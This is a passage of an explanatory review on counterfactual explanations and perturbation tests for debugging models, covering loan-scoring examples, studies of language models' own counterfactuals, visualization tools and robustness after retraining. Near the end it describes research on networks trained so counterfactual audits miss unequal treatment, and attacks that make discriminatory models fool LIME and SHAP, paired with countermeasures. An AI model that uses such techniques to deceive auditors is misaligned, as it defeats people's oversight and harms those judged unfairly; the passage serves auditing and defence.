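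Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treats features as independent, and they defended that choice. Changing one feature alone is the right test when an applicant uses a counterfactual to check her file for mistakes, because a clerk who mistypes her income does not change her debt ratio at the same time. They also argued that an accurate causal model of how the features affect each other is very difficult to build and to explain to the public.

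Text has dependencies too, so an edit can contradict the rest of a question. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether language models' medical answers depend on the patient's race and sex by adding an opening such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to exam questions. The answer changed in 20.3 percent of 5,400 comparisons. But if a question did not already open with the patient's age, the program wrote 45, so even a case about a newborn could begin by describing a 45-year-old. Some answers may have changed because of such contradictions, so Purkayastha and colleagues call this a stress test and not a clean causal experiment.

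### Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

With a language model, a developer can skip the search and ask the model in a single prompt what would have changed its answer. The developer can then test whether the proposed counterfactual is valid, meaning that the model gives the predicted output when run on it. This test needs a fresh conversation so that the earlier answer cannot influence the new one.

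Testing whether the proposed change was larger than necessary is much harder, because nobody can list every possible text. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) avoided this difficulty by using small tables converted into sentences. One task was to predict from age and education whether a person earned over $50,000. The others concerned house prices and heart disease, with four features each. Each dataset contained every combination of the permitted values, between 1,600 and 1,936 instances. Running a model on every instance revealed its whole decision boundary and the nearest counterfactual for each instance.

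They tested seven models, first asking for a counterfactual and then for the smallest change that would produce one. The results for OpenAI's o3 show the pattern. Overshoot is how much farther a valid reply is from the original input than the nearest counterfactual is, averaged over all valid replies and expressed as a share of the largest distance in the dataset.

| o3 | Asked for a counterfactual | Asked for the smallest change |
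|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% on all three tasks | About 40% |
| Overshoot, income task | 16% | 2% |
| Overshoot, house prices | 42% | 1% |
| Overshoot, heart disease | 50% | 2% |
| Exactly the nearest | 0% to 4% | 18% to 26% |

Average validity across the seven models on the income task fell from 97 to 36 percent when the prompt asked for the smallest change. The models found an exact nearest counterfactual 2.9 percent of the time with the simple request and 14.9 percent with the request for the smallest change. No model found one more than 32 percent of the time on any task.

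When o3 had to change a house so that it would be worth more than $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46 percent of cases. These edits were valid, but almost any model would call such a house expensive, so a developer learns little about the point at which this model's prediction changes. When o3 made small edits instead, most of them did not change the prediction, even though they look more informative. A clinician told that slightly lower blood pressure would have changed the prediction would usually have been misled.

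Mayne and colleagues then looked for the cause. The pattern persisted with three other distance measures and with twenty wordings of each prompt, though they ran these checks only on Llama 3.3 70B. On the income task, 91.4 percent of that model's invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question, so an unstable boundary was not the main problem. Difficulty with arithmetic was not enough to explain the pattern either, because o3 picked the nearest of four houses correctly in all 1,000 trials.

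The reasoning of another model, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, gave a better clue. In 30 samples, the model compared distances competently but never tried to predict its own answer, and it often referred to the classifier as if it were a different system. Explicit instructions to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent. Standard training does not reward such predictions, and Mayne and colleagues suggest new training objectives may be necessary.

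Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models on a wider range of text and found that validity depended heavily on the task. On short film reviews, six of the seven models produced valid counterfactuals more than 80 percent of the time. On school mathematics problems, where the model had to rewrite the question so that its answer became a given number, validity ranged from 0 to 13 percent.

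In one case, a Llama model correctly answered 16 to a problem about the weight of a parcel, and the target answer for its edited version was 25. The model changed one quantity from two pounds to three, which made the correct answer 22, and then answered the new problem with 26. A test that counted any change in the output as a success would have passed this edit.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also showed why the second run needs a fresh conversation. When the earlier exchange stayed in the conversation, the validity of one Mistral model on the mathematics problems rose from 0 to 86 percent. That exchange contained the target number, so the model could repeat it without solving anything. On some other tasks, keeping the exchange lowered validity.

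Larger models are better at editing a text so that their own answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compared ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the reviews, the success rate rose from 4 percent for the smallest Llama model to 89 percent for the largest. This does not contradict Mayne and colleagues, who saw no clear link between general ability and success, because their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, while Kalyvas and colleagues started at one billion. Kalyvas and colleagues had not mapped the models' decision boundaries, so they could measure how much of the text survived but not whether a smaller edit would have worked.

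Another problem comes from a common prompt, which asks the model to first list the words that decided its answer and then edit only those. Its edits then tend to match the words that human annotators marked as evidence. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, the share of edits that fell on these words rose from 54 to 60 percent, but the success rate fell from 94 to 83 percent. A developer who judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less accurate ones.

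Purkayastha and colleagues asked six models to make the smallest plausible change to a medical case so that a specified different answer became correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. One success doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, which doubled the correct dose of heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In one failure, a model changed a patient with bowel disease from a man to a woman, but its answer stayed the same. The best model, MedGemma 27B, succeeded in 63.3 percent of attempts, although it answered 87.1 percent of the original questions correctly. Language models judged whether the changes were plausible, with no clinician involved. The target was the first different option on the answer sheet, so some targets may have required more than a small change. The low success rate therefore probably exaggerates the models' weakness.

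None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so current failure rates may well be lower. But a developer still has little reason to accept a proposed counterfactual unchecked, because checking it takes only one rerun, or several if the model samples its answers.

A proposed counterfactual that reverses the decision but changes the input more than necessary can still be a useful starting point. Suppose a language model suggests an income of 100 for the loan applicant. The developer can test the midpoint between 40 and 100, keep the half in which the decision changes, and repeat. Six runs, at incomes of 70, 55, 47.5, 51.25, 53.125 and 54.06, show that the boundary lies between 53.1 and 54.1. This search only finds where the decision changes as income varies, and a smaller change to a different feature might also reverse it.

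## What can developers check with these tools before release?

Varying one applicant's income shows where the model's decision for that applicant changes. Before releasing the model, a developer needs to know how it behaves for everyone it will score, and has to decide in advance what result would count as a fault.

### From a policy to a repeatable test

The bank's policy that a single missed payment is minor can serve as an example, with invented figures.

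1. State the expected behaviour in a form that a rerun could contradict. Here, among refused applicants with one missed payment, removing it should reverse at most 5 percent of the refusals.
2. Choose a group of cases. A bank rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the developer takes 1,000 past borrowers with one missed payment whom the new model would refuse.
3. Perturb every case in the same way. Setting missed payments to zero adds half a point, which reverses the refusal for everyone who scored from −0.5 to just under zero. Suppose this is 140 people, or 14 percent. The model fails the test.
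4. Compare wrong predictions with right ones. Suppose 600 of the borrowers repaid, so refusing them would have been wrong. The change reverses 119 of these refusals (20 percent) but only 21 of the 400 right ones (5 percent).
5. Save the group, the perturbation and the 5 percent limit as a test, and run it again after every retraining.

The comparison in step 4 suggests a fault but does not show where it is. Raising every income by 6,250 also adds half a point and would reverse the same 140 refusals, so the bank may be too strict with everyone near the boundary. The developer can check this by looking at past borrowers who had no missed payments and scored in the same range. If about 85 percent of them repaid, as 119 of the 140 did, the threshold is too strict for both groups. If fewer repaid, the formula gives missed payments too much weight.

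The developer should set the limit before seeing any results. For example, Microsoft's *Share Responsible AI insights using the Responsible AI scorecard (preview)* describes a process in which a product manager gives the data science team target values for accuracy and fairness, and the team produces a report showing whether the model meets them.

A test that searches for counterfactuals also needs fixed search settings. In the loan example, changing the spread of the debt ratio from 8 to 15 switched the nearest counterfactual from a change in income to a change in debt. If the developer recalculates the spread from new data at each retraining, the test result can change even when the model has not.

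### Pooling counterfactuals

A single counterfactual shows one way to change one output, and there may be many others. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021) introduced a system that masks parts of a text and has a language model refill them until a classifier gives a chosen label. They compared MiCE's edits with people's edits of the same 76 film reviews. Both sets of edits changed the classifier's prediction, but on average MiCE changed only about 30 percent of the words that the people had changed.

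One edit can still suggest what to investigate. In a reading test, a passenger jokingly thanks a pilot for "two trips", meaning the passenger's first and last, and the model wrongly answered that he had flown twice. MiCE edited the passage so that the passenger thanks the pilot for "tricks", and removed the line about a first and last time. The model then answered correctly. Ross and colleagues suggest that a developer might investigate whether the model fails to understand non-literal language. One passage is not enough to establish this, so the developer would need to test many jokes and figures of speech.

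Ross and colleagues did pool the edits for their film review classifier. They took 902 reviews for which a very small edit had changed the label, and calculated for each word

removal ratio = share of all removals / share of all words in the reviews

A ratio of 5 means that MiCE removed the word five times as often as its frequency would predict. Dividing by frequency keeps common words such as "the" from dominating the list. When the target label was negative, the removed words with the highest ratios included "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10", and the inserted words with the highest ratios included "1", "4" and "awful". In one overwhelmingly positive review, changing the rating from 7/10 to 4/10 was enough to make the prediction negative.

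This classifier was 95.9 percent accurate on its test set, so accuracy alone did not reveal its reliance on ratings. A rating is good evidence of a reviewer's opinion, and relying on it may do no harm where every review contains one. It becomes a fault if the developer plans to use the model on text without ratings. The pooled edits do not show how much accuracy would fall on such text, but the developer can find out by deleting the ratings from the test reviews and running the model again. MiCE took about 15 seconds per review, so pooling edits from 5,000 reviews would take roughly 21 hours if they were processed one after another.

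For tabular data, developers can calculate the share of counterfactuals that change each column. DiCE, which searches for several different counterfactuals at once, also calculates feature importance scores from its results, for a single input or a whole dataset, according to InterpretML's *Rolling out DiCE for sklearn and regression models*. But separate scores for each feature don't show which features change together. If income and missed payments each change in half of the counterfactuals, the same applicants may need both changes, or different applicants may need one each.

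### Comparing groups side by side

*AdViCE* (Gomez, Holter and colleagues, 2021) presents a visualization tool that keeps these combinations in view. It works on tabular data and on models with two possible outcomes. The tool first divides each numerical feature into bins, with the middle bins spanning four standard deviations around the mean and one bin at each end for extreme values. A greedy search then moves one feature at a time to another bin or category, choosing the move that shifts the prediction most. The search stops when the decision flips or when it reaches a limit on the number of features changed or the number of bins any feature may cross.

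Suppose one bin in the loan example is 10 of income, 8 points of debt ratio or one missed payment. Improving a feature by one bin then adds 0.80, 0.48 or 0.50 to the score, respectively. Starting from −1.1, the search raises income to 50 and then to 60, which gives a score of 0.5 and approval. If each feature can move by at most one bin, the search raises income to 50 and removes the missed payment, for a score of 0.2. If the search is also limited to one feature, it finds no counterfactual.

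The limits therefore also affect the pooled results. AdViCE draws counterfactuals as arrows between bins, so an applicant for whom the search fails gets no arrow. A developer should check how many applicants are missing before concluding anything about the whole group.

Each feature has a column on the screen that shows two groups side by side. The user can select the groups by predicted score, feature values or whether the prediction was right. Histograms show how the groups differ. Green arrows show changes that would turn a negative prediction positive, and red arrows show the reverse. Pointing at an arrow highlights all the changes in the same counterfactual.

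Gomez and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a model that uses home-equity credit applications to predict whether an applicant always paid on time or was 90 days late at least once. They first compared applicants predicted to pay on time with those predicted to be late, and three features stood out, including an external risk estimate. Then, among applicants predicted to pay on time, they compared the correct predictions with the mistaken ones. The two groups looked almost identical, but more than half of the correct cases had a risk estimate between 80 and 82, compared with fewer than a fifth of the mistaken ones.

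Almost all of the counterfactuals changed the average number of months that the applicant's accounts had been on file, a pattern the histograms had not shown. Gomez and colleagues consider this a problem because applicants cannot quickly lengthen their credit history. This limits the advice a bank can give, but a feature that applicants cannot change can still be a sound predictor. To validate the model, a credit officer has to judge whether account age should count for so much.

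The greedy search may also exaggerate the model's dependence on this feature. It always makes the change with the largest effect, so one strong feature can appear in nearly every counterfactual even when other changes would also work. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that changing only features applicants control might also flip decisions, and that their interface could not restrict the search to those features while the user was working. A developer could hold the months on file constant and repeat the search to see how many decisions still flip.

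Another result looks more like a fault. For applicants with bad predictions, the counterfactuals often raised the number of recent credit inquiries above the values for applicants with good predictions, although lenders usually treat many recent inquiries as a warning sign. Gomez and colleagues suggest that either the model has learned a distorted profile of a good applicant or the search limits were too loose. A developer could tell which by raising the number of inquiries one step at a time and watching the score. If the score improves within the normal range, the fault affects real applicants. If it improves only at values that no applicant has, tighter limits would remove the odd counterfactuals.

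The paper evaluates AdViCE through this use case and does not measure how developers perform with it. The use case shows that the tool can lead developers to useful questions about a model, but not that they find more faults when they use it.

### When an implausible edit points to a wrong prediction

Developers often have to judge a prediction before anyone knows the right answer. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Murali and colleagues, 2021) studied this at Facebook, where models check proposed code changes during review. One model predicts whether a change will slow the software down, another whether its test plan should include a screenshot, and a third whether it could let untrusted data spread through the program.

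The method hides one or more tokens of the code, asks a language model to fill the gaps with plausible code and runs the classifier again. It tries single tokens first and then adds more to the most promising set. It replaces every occurrence of a repeated name, because engineers had found inconsistent renaming useless. In one illustration, the classifier predicts a slowdown for a change that calls a function named genHandle. Replacing this call with one to genSimple removes the warning, so the developer can start with that line.

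Three Facebook engineers and researchers assessed 30 predictions about slowdowns and screenshots, each with up to five counterfactuals. They rated the explanations useful or very useful in 25 cases, and correctly judged whether the prediction was right in 26. The study had no comparison without counterfactuals, so it is unknown how many they would have judged correctly from the code alone. One participant warned of confirmation bias, since an explanation that fits a reviewer's expectations can make a wrong prediction more convincing.

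The participants' strongest clue that a prediction was wrong was an unreasonable counterfactual. Suppose the slowdown warning disappears when an edit changes only a call that displays a button. A reviewer who knows that this call doesn't affect speed can conclude that the model is wrong about one of the two versions, because both should get the same prediction. Cito and colleagues treat this as a strong hint that the original prediction is wrong, but the error could instead be in the prediction for the edited code, so the reviewer still has to examine the original code.

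For the third model, Cito and colleagues sampled 30 code changes and found counterfactuals of at most five tokens for only 11 of them. Two members of the research team judged that in 10 of these 11, at least one of the top five counterfactuals matched the reasons that experts had given. The search took 30 seconds to 10 minutes per code change, so Facebook could run it in advance and attach the results to the review.

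### What other tools show

Several tools let developers do parts of this workflow without writing a search. Google Research's launch post *The What-If Tool* describes the software as a way to test, without writing code, how changing a data point affects a prediction and whether a model performs differently for different groups.

Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard combines counterfactuals with other checks. A user can find a group with many errors, then open individual cases to see the nearest examples with a different prediction or edit the values by hand. The dashboard handles only tables and displays up to 5,000 data points. It finds counterfactuals with DiCE, whose permitted ranges for values do not exclude every impossible change. InterpretML's *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE* gives the example that a 22-year-old cannot become 20, even though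 20 is a possible age.

In *SparCAssist* (Zhang, Setty and Anand, 2022), the user judges the counterfactuals. The tool shows a sentence from a film review beside versions with up to five words replaced, and the user rates from 1 to 5 how well each new prediction matches their expectations. The sentence's risk score is the average of 5 minus each rating. If replacing "movie" with "film" turns a positive prediction negative, the score should be high. Because the tool looks for edits that flip the prediction, the score measures how unreasonable those flips are, not how often ordinary rewording would cause one. Zhang and colleagues had planned but not yet run a user study when they published the tool.

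*Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduces LLM Analyzer, a tool that runs every altered prompt five times because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The tool records the behaviour rate, which is the share of answers that show a behaviour the user has specified, such as recommending a particular drug. Each row of its table is an altered prompt, and each column is a phrase that the prompt keeps or omits. The user can group the rows to see how two phrases together affect the behaviour.

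In one worked example, GPT-3.5 recommends the antibiotic nitrofurantoin for a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant, the correct exam answer. The drug is unsuitable at 38 weeks, so the user changes 22 to 38 and expects a different recommendation. The behaviour rate, here the share of sampled responses that recommend nitrofurantoin, falls below one half for most versions of the prompt but stays higher for some. The model evidently responds to the stage of pregnancy, but not reliably enough for a treatment decision. Five samples per prompt give only a rough rate, so a release test would need more.

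Eight people tried LLM Analyzer on a question-answering task and rated it 4.12 out of 5 on average for helping them understand the model. Cheng and colleagues also interviewed six researchers, but acknowledge that they did not test the tool on real debugging.

### Which tools are still maintained

The What-If Tool has barely changed since Wexler (2021), in *WIT 1.8.0 launched*, announced version 1.8.0 in January 2021. The current package is Google PAIR's *witwidget 1.8.1*. PAIR, the Google group that makes the tool, also makes a newer one with many of the same functions. Google PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* describes software for text, images and tables that lets users edit inputs by hand, generate counterfactuals automatically, and compare two models side by side. Version 1.3, which SourceForge (2024) dates to October 2024, extended its prompt debugging to models such as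 Gemini and Llama. In March 2026 the project page still described LIT as under active development by a small team, although Google PAIR's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* was still the latest package in July.

Microsoft still supports its dashboard. In *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio*, Smith (2025) asked why an older set of explanations had disappeared, and a Microsoft moderator replied that the company had retired it and directed users to the dashboard. The package index piwheels' *azureml-responsibleai* lists a February 2026 release of the related Azure software. However, Microsoft Research's *DiCE* (2019) now carries a notice that the research project behind the counterfactual component has concluded, and the latest release in piwheels' *dice-ml* dates from July 2025. The code remains available, so developers can still use DiCE in a pre-release test.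 They should record its version with the other settings so that they don't mistake a later change in DiCE's search for a change in the model.

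## How do perturbations reveal that a model or its explanation is unstable?

Instability is a change in a decision or an explanation caused by something that should not matter, such as the wording of a prompt or the random seed used in training. When a repeated test gives a different result, the cause may be the model, the explanation method or chance. The problems in this table are easy to confuse, but each needs its own check and response.

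| What happens | How to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A language model answers the same prompt differently | Repeat the unchanged prompt | Report rates with a margin of error, and take more samples |
| A decision flips after an irrelevant change | Try several irrelevant changes and compare them with unchanged runs | Retrain the model, or send the affected cases to a person |
| A counterfactual stops working after retraining | Run it on many retrained models | Measure how far the boundary moved, and leave room to spare |
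| Nearly identical inputs get very different counterfactuals | Start the search from several points | Keep the closest result, and improve the search |

### Random variation in sampled answers

Suppose a developer runs a prompt 30 times, edits one phrase and runs the new version 30 times. If the behaviour rates are p₁ and p₂, the approximate 95 percent margin on their difference is

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/30 + p₂(1 − p₂)/30)

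When both rates are near one half, this comes to about 25 percentage points. If the behaviour appears in 18 of 30 answers before the edit and 12 of 30 after it, the 20-point drop is within the margin, so the edit may have had no effect. With only five runs per prompt, as in LLM Analyzer, the margin is about 62 points. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 190 runs of each version.

The formula fails when a rate is close to zero or one. If the behaviour appears in none of the 30 answers to either version, the margin is zero, as if the developer knew both rates exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals calculated this way for fewer than a few hundred data points and recommends alternatives, including the Wilson score interval. For a rate of 0 out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 11 percent.

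If a developer tests 20 edits that have no effect, about one will exceed the 95 percent margin by chance, so the developer should repeat any promising result on fresh samples.

### Changes that should not matter

An edit that changes a prompt's meaning also changes its wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9 percent of the answers, and paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9 percent is not by itself evidence of gender bias.

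Yang and colleagues therefore compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. An earlier study had reported that patients' gender and writing style influenced models' treatment decisions. When Yang and colleagues applied their comparison to that study, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect. However, they still found gender bias when models predicted people's occupations from their biographies.

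If paraphrasing one sentence changes one answer in seven, the model is unreliable for medical questions whatever the patient's gender, unless repeated runs of the unchanged prompt vary just as much. Even if paraphrases and gender swaps change answers at similar rates, paraphrases might push answers both ways, while changing a man to a woman might mostly push them towards less treatment. Yang and colleagues test for direction separately. They also compare answer probabilities, because a fall from 95 to 85 percent is a real change even though the answer stays the same.

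Some apparent instability comes from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to language models in 12 templates. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, ranged from 25 to 90 percent when they scored it by the probabilities of the answer options. When they had another language model judge the written answers instead, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

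Average accuracy can stay level while individual answers change. Human annotators graded Gemma-2 on 50 harder science questions and found that it was consistently right or consistently wrong across all 12 templates on only 52 percent of the questions. Hua and colleagues had turned off random sampling, so chance variation between runs does not explain this. Average accuracy is enough for a developer who only needs to rank models, but if the model makes decisions about individuals, the developer has to check each case.

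Newer models give mixed results when their prompts are paraphrased. *AlienBench* (2026) measures how novel language models' outputs are. Mistral Large 4 scored 5.16 with the standard prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five paraphrases, the largest average shift of any model tested. Each paraphrase had only ten answers, so chance may explain part of the shift. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a more careful test, which used choices such as whether to shelter a dog or a watercolour from the rain first. The researchers discarded a paraphrase if either of two judges found that it changed the meaning or the constraints of the task. They found no statistically reliable shift in any of four models on the 262 prompts that remained.

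A developer who finds that paraphrases change the model's decisions can add paraphrased examples to the training data. They can also run each case in several wordings and send it to a person when the answers differ.

### Mapping where an agent's action stays the same

When an agent's environment is small, a developer can find every nearby change that leaves its action the same. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, did this for agents in simple games. An agent's policy is the function that picks an action from the current state of the game. For a given state, their method finds the robustness region, which is the connected set of surrounding states where the policy picks the same action. It also finds the nearest states where the policy picks a different one:

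1. Describe the state as a list of factors, such as a taxi's position and its passenger's location. One step changes a number by one or switches a category.
2. Run the policy on every state one step away.
3. If the action is the same, add that state to the region and test its neighbours too. If the action differs, record the state as a counterfactual and go no further in that direction.
4. When no untested neighbours remain, keep the counterfactuals closest to the starting state.

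In a taxi game, Elashkin and Grumberg compared policies from different stages of training. In one state, the taxi had to drive south to reach its passenger. The half-trained policy drove north, and its region contained only that one state, so any single step changed the action. The fully trained policy drove south, and its region contained 125 states.

A small region can reflect correct behavior. When the taxi was already at the passenger's location, the region shrank from nine states to three during training. The untrained policy drove into a wall, while the trained one picked up the passenger. The trained policy's three states differed only in the destination, which does not matter for a pickup, and picking up passengers in many other states would be wrong.

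In another game, an agent crossing an empty room moved forward in a region of just two states, and shifting it by one cell made it turn. Elashkin and Grumberg call this brittle, but an empty room often has several equally short routes to the goal, so the turn may not make its route longer. A developer can let the agent continue from the altered state to see whether it still reaches the goal.

### Counterfactuals after retraining

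Suppose the bank retrains its loan model and the constant moves from −2 to −2.2. The applicant who raised her income to 53.75 now scores −0.2, so the bank still refuses her. She would need an income of 56.25.

Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, measured how often this happens with neural networks. For each counterfactual, they calculated

invalidation rate = share of retrained models that give the counterfactual a different output from the base model's

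For each of six datasets, the researchers trained a base model, generated counterfactuals from it and then trained two sets of 100 variants. One set differed from the base model only in the random seed that fixes the starting weights. Each variant in the other set kept the starting weights but left out one training example. They compared five methods of generating counterfactuals, including two versions of the distance-minimising method. The table gives the average invalidation rates on three lending datasets, first with one example removed and then with a new seed.

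| Method | German credit | US home-equity credit | Taiwanese credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of changes | 41% / 56% | 30% / 43% | 30% / 78% |
| Smallest straight-line distance | 36% / 56% | 55% / 61% | 27% / 72% |
| Adversarial attack with a growing radius | 28% / 61% | 4% / 11% | 4% / 24% |
| Distance plus a penalty for unrealistic inputs | 25% / 40% | 25% / 34% | 29% / 53% |
| Search inside a generative model of the data | 20% / 35% | 5% / 15% | 2% / 20% |
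| Stable Neighbor Search, starting from the smallest sum of changes | 0% / 7% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 4% |

The highest rate was 94 percent, for the adversarial attack on a dataset about seizures.

Moving farther from the original input works reliably for the loan formula, which has one flat boundary. An income of 60 gives a score of 0.5, so the loan is still approved if the constant falls as low as −2.5. A neural network's boundary can bend, so moving away from one part of it may bring the input closer to another. Black and colleagues found that a counterfactual's distance explained 17 percent of the variation in invalidation rates on the home-equity data and 6 percent or less on the other five datasets.

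Stable Neighbor Search starts from an existing counterfactual and looks nearby for a point where the model is confident and its output does not change sharply. The resulting counterfactuals were more stable but farther from the original input, with the average distance on the German data rising from 1.33 to 3.40. Some extra distance therefore seems necessary, but the counterfactual also has to land where the model's output is stable.

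The results also depend on how the model changes. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) tested six methods designed for robustness and two ordinary ones against eight kinds of model change. One of the six gives a probabilistic guarantee against small changes to the model's weights. On a breast cancer dataset, 94 percent of its counterfactuals survived such changes, but only 11 percent survived retraining from new starting weights, which the guarantee does not cover. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) also offers a guarantee for a given size of model change, so a developer would have to check that the planned retraining does not exceed that size.

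RobX, the most stable method, uses perturbations to test each counterfactual it proposes. It runs the current model on small random variations of the proposal and, if the scores are too low or vary too much, moves the proposal towards a training example that passes the test. For every dataset and kind of model change, at least 99.4 percent of its counterfactuals remained valid. On the home-equity data, they were 2.2 or 3.1 times as far from the original applicants, depending on the setting, as those from Wachter and colleagues' method, but only 52 percent of that method's counterfactuals remained valid. A simple nearest-neighbour method moved applicants almost as far as the milder RobX setting, but only 83 percent of its counterfactuals remained valid.

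A developer should therefore start from the changes the bank expects, such as yearly retraining on new data, then train several models that way and test the counterfactuals on all of them. Kostrzewa and Zięba also recommend reporting how many requests produced a valid counterfactual before the model changed. For one method on a wine dataset, only 73 percent of the proposed counterfactuals were valid before the change, and 93 percent of those remained valid afterward.

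### Is a fragile counterfactual the model's fault?

A search for the nearest counterfactual stops at the decision boundary, so a small perturbation can undo its result. In *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, Virgolin and Fracaros (2022) proved that a person who follows the nearest counterfactual but falls even slightly short on a feature they were told to change does not get the new decision. If they did, their smaller change would be a nearer counterfactual.

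The same is true when the boundary moves instead of the person. At an income of 53.75, the loan applicant scores exactly zero. If retraining is equally likely to raise or lower the constant by 0.008, half of the retrained models would refuse her, an invalidation rate of 50 percent, even though the income she needs changes by only 100.

Kostrzewa and Zięba found that retraining on a resampled training set changed about 5 percent of predictions on ordinary test cases, and no other kind of model change they tested altered more. Yet between 32 and 48 percent of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method failed, depending on the dataset. A high rate of failed counterfactuals is therefore weak evidence that a model is unstable for most applicants.

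Random movement of the boundary does not explain rates far above 50 percent, such as the 78 percent on the Taiwanese data. A likely cause is that the search picks the direction in which the base model's boundary happens to be closest, while in other training runs the boundary in that direction is usually farther away. Such a counterfactual reflects one training run, so a developer can't assume that it shows what the model will rely on after retraining.

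The developer can judge the model itself by measuring how far the boundary moves when the model is retrained. Suppose 20 retrained loan models put this applicant's threshold between 53.2 and 54.3. The counterfactual of 53.75 may fail on many of them, but their thresholds are close together. If the thresholds range from 45 to 65 instead, the outcome for many real applicants depends on the random seed. The developer could then try a simpler model, more training data or an average of several models.

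### When the applicant's circumstances change

A counterfactual can also fail while the model stays the same. If the loan applicant's income reaches only 53, she can still try to earn another 750. But if she misses another payment in the meantime, she cannot undo it, and the income she needs rises to 60. Virgolin and Fracaros treat these cases separately because a person can always make up a shortfall in a feature they are already changing, while a change in another feature may be permanent.

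One study added plausible disturbances to five datasets, such as savings that turn out 10 percent lower than planned, and applied 100 random disturbances to each counterfactual. Reaching the original target after a disturbance generally took 5 to 10 times the planned effort in total, and more than 100 times in one dataset. These figures may be too high, because another combination of changes might have won approval with less effort.

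Planning for disturbances from the start required between one and seven times as much effort from the person as the ordinary counterfactual, but usually left much less to repair. For the features that the person changes, the search only needs to add the largest expected setback to that effort. For the features left unchanged, it must run the model on a sample of possible disturbances, which takes longer and did not always help.

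### Different counterfactuals for nearly identical inputs

Two nearly identical applicants should be nearly the same distance from approval. If both were refused and every feature may change, the distances to their nearest counterfactuals cannot differ by more than the distance between the applicants. If income has a spread of 10, the loan applicant is 1.375 deviations from approval, and someone with an income of 40.1 is 1.365 away. The difference, 0.01, equals the distance between them. A larger difference would mean that at least one search had missed a closer counterfactual. Even when both searches are correct, the proposed changes may differ, because raising income and cutting debt can be about equally distant routes to approval.

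A dishonest model owner can exploit searches that miss the nearest counterfactual. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks so that a gradient search from the original input ends at a distant counterfactual, while a search from a slightly altered input ends at a close one. One network predicted violent crime in American communities. An auditor using Wachter and colleagues' method would find an average distance to the counterfactual of 35.7 for majority-black communities and 35.3 for the others, which looks like equal treatment.

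After a small change to the inputs for the other communities, the same search found counterfactuals at an average distance of 1.8, about 20 times closer. Slack and colleagues measured this distance from the unaltered inputs, so the closer counterfactuals already existed before the change. The manipulated network was 80.9 percent accurate, compared with 81.2 percent for an ordinary one, so an accuracy test would not have exposed the manipulation.

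Adding random noise to the starting point was the most effective change to the search. It reduced the hidden advantage to a factor of 1.2, and the manipulated network's accuracy fell to 75.3 percent. An auditor can therefore start the search from several noisy copies of each input and keep the valid counterfactual closest to the original.

### Explanations chosen to hide a fault

A lender can also mislead people without altering the model, by choosing which valid counterfactual to show. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call a counterfactual cherry-picked if the provider's own rule ranks another available one higher. In their example, the lender's rule is to prefer explanations that change the fewest features. The lender tells a rejected woman to earn more and work two more years, but doesn't tell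 her that changing only her gender would have reversed the decision.

Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could notice this by running DiCE on census data with many different seeds, both allowing and forbidding changes to sensitive features. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted search changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one, so the concealment did not reliably make the explanations look worse. The number of explanations also mattered. In one test, the first ten showed no sign of a problem, but a better counterfactual existed for eight of the first 100.

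Hinns and colleagues recommend fixed, reproducible procedures instead of relying on detection afterwards. Even if a result is reproducible, the provider may have tried several seeds and published the most convenient one. An auditor who can run the model can test it more directly by changing only the gender in each application and checking whether the decision flips.

Some models can pass even an auditor's own perturbation tests. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews attacks on LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods that perturb an input to estimate how much each feature contributed. In experiments on predicting income and reoffending, both methods made discriminatory models look fair. Hinns and colleagues explain that perturbed instances often look unlike real data, so a model can treat the two differently. An auditor can make these attacks harder by using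 realistic perturbations and by comparing decisions on real applicants who are similar in most respects but differ in gender.

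## Do explanations help developers find faults they did not suspect?

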